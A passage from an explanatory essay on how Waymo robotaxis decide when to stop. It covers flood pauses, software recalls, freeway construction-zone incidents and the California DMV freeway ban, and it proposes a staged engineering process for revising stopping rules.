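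The reports don't show how many of these stops were needless. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as apparently "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. A car disabled by water went in too far, while a car that stopped before the water was right to stop if it was deep and stopped needlessly if it was a puddle. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* calls one of the cars disabled, which suggests that both kinds of error may have occurred that morning. If remote staff drove the passenger's car, the stop would count as an immobilization in California's new reports, but the form would not record the depth of the water.

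Five days later, Waymo suspended the service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storms arrived, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. Waymo had used the same tactic before the recall, pausing in San Francisco for a flash-flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A pause makes sense while nobody can trust the cars to tell a puddle from a flood, and it keeps streets clear for emergency crews. But it stops the cars from mistaking one for the other only by cancelling trips, so it doesn't change their rule for water.

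### Recalls for too little caution

Waymo has also recalled its software several times because cars failed to avoid things they should have. In May 2024 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The company recalled 672 cars and said its software had given the pole a low damage score and its map lacked the alley's hard edge. The recall is a rare public example of a robotaxi company estimating what contact with an object would do, as a harm-based cost requires. The danger in that approach is that the car may score a bag too high and stop needlessly, or score a pole too low and hit it.

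In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Like a dangling twig, a chain across a driveway is thin and gives the sensors little to detect. Engineers who train a car to ignore twigs have to make sure it still stops for chains.

The June 2026 recall is more revealing, because avoiding other hazards helped cause cars to drive into freeway construction zones. It covered 3,871 driving systems that might enter these zones at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to two causes, failing to recognise the zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they hadn't recognised. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay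 Area incidents to one or both causes, without specifying which applied to each car.

A ranked rulebook would produce the wrong priority if it placed avoiding freeway hazards above staying out of closed lanes. The recall report doesn't identify the hazards the cars were avoiding. If any were harmless, a car could have put road workers in danger for no benefit. If they were real, the car still needed to weigh one danger against another, and making it more cautious about every obstacle would not have helped.

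Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a fix. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere that same day. The company said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

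On November 20 Waymo issued another recall, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, explains that in a "traffic break", patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold drivers back, often so a crew can clear debris or a crash further on. The road beyond the patrol cars looks empty, so a car that judges only the objects it can detect may find nothing in its way. A human driver infers a reason to stay behind them, just as a driver brakes for a ball because a child may follow.

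The DMV imposed the freeway ban using a power it had gained only in April. Before then it could suspend or revoke a company's permit but not impose a narrower limit. When Cruise's cars kept blocking streets in 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Now it can restrict service on one type of road, in one area or in one kind of weather and leave the rest running.

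Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the ban is lifted, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those conditions don't mention needless stops. A car that braked for every cone on the hard shoulder might meet them but would be dangerous in freeway traffic. The DMV would have better grounds for lifting the ban if it also asked how the cars behave next to cones that don't close a lane.

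### Changing the rule

These cases suggest an order of work for changing a rule that makes cars stop too often or too rarely.

The engineers should first find out what caused the stop. For the Austin puddle, they could run the correct-label test with the true depth of the water in place of a label. If the simulated car drives on, the real one lacked a reliable estimate of the depth, or its rule for unknown depths was too strict. They should also check whether the real car stopped because of an operating limit, such as a road closure added in a map update. One stop can mislead, so they need to collect similar ones and see whether they share a cause.

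Engineers should then write down the distinction the rule lacks, in terms the car can measure. A rule to avoid "dangerous water" is too vague, and a rule to avoid all water would stop the cars whenever it rained. The new rule might let a car cross still water less than 10 centimetres deep at low speed and require it to turn back from anything deeper or moving. The 10 centimetres is only an example, and they would have to set the limit for each vehicle.

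For this rule, the car has to estimate the water's depth. A detailed map records the height of the dry road, and the edge of the water shows how high the surface is. If the road dips 60 centimetres under a bridge and the water's edge is 50 centimetres below the top of the dip, the water is about 10 centimetres deep at its lowest point. The car can check this estimate against how far the water reaches up other cars' wheels. But AccuWeather warns that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, in which case the map is wrong. So the rule also has to cover what the car does when it can't estimate the depth, including where it waits. Turning into a side street early is better than waiting in the only passable lane.

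Before releasing the new rule, the engineers need to test it for both needless stops and failures to stop. They could use the San Antonio road and the Austin puddle as a pair of tests if they can reconstruct the water depths. They also need to rerun the tests from earlier recalls, even those that seem unrelated, because fixing one problem can cause another. In the case of the June recall, a team working only on freeway hazards could have improved the car's score on the team's own tests while sending it through the cones. A test with debris in one lane and a closed lane beside it would have exposed the conflict.

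The next step is to run the new rule in the background while the old one controls the car, and to record each case in which the two disagree. At the invented rates given earlier, the new rule would skip about 900 of the old rule's needless stops per million miles, plus one or two of its stops for real hazards. Because the car stopped in these cases, its cameras had time for a close look, and reviewers can examine every disagreement instead of searching through every mile. Before the new rule controls a car, they can therefore estimate how many more hazards it would miss. This works best for loosening a rule. If the new rule is stricter, the car drives on where the new rule would have stopped it, and the recording can't show how long the car would have waited or what the traffic behind it would have done.

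The company can then release the new rule to a few cars. The benefit will appear long before the harm. Over the first 100,000 miles, needless stops would fall from about 120 to 30, an obvious drop. The cars would miss 0.2 hazards on average over that distance, so there is about an 82 per cent chance of recording none, even though the rate has quadrupled. Over 10 million miles, the company would expect about 20 missed hazards instead of 5, a change that would be hard to overlook. A first month with no missed hazards is therefore a poor reason to release the rule to every car. The company should decide in advance how many miles each stage will last and how many missed hazards would make it go back to the old rule.

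Stages should differ in conditions as well as size. A million miles in a dry summer hardly test a water rule. Ordinary freeway miles likewise add little evidence about a June remedy for construction zones. It is more useful to know how many zones the cars met after the remedy and how they handled them.

Once every car has the new rule, the company has to keep watching both counts and remove the temporary limits the rule was meant to replace. Emergency restrictions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. Waymo kept its early rule about asking a person at dark junctions until the power cut. If each temporary limit had a review date, someone would have to decide whether the cars still need it.

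A company must file a recall report when it corrects a safety defect, but it can change its stopping rules in an ordinary software update without telling the public. So nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its software changed between the incidents at the flooded road in San Antonio and the puddle in Austin. If companies published a dated list of changes to their stopping rules alongside both counts, others could check whether correcting one error had caused the other.
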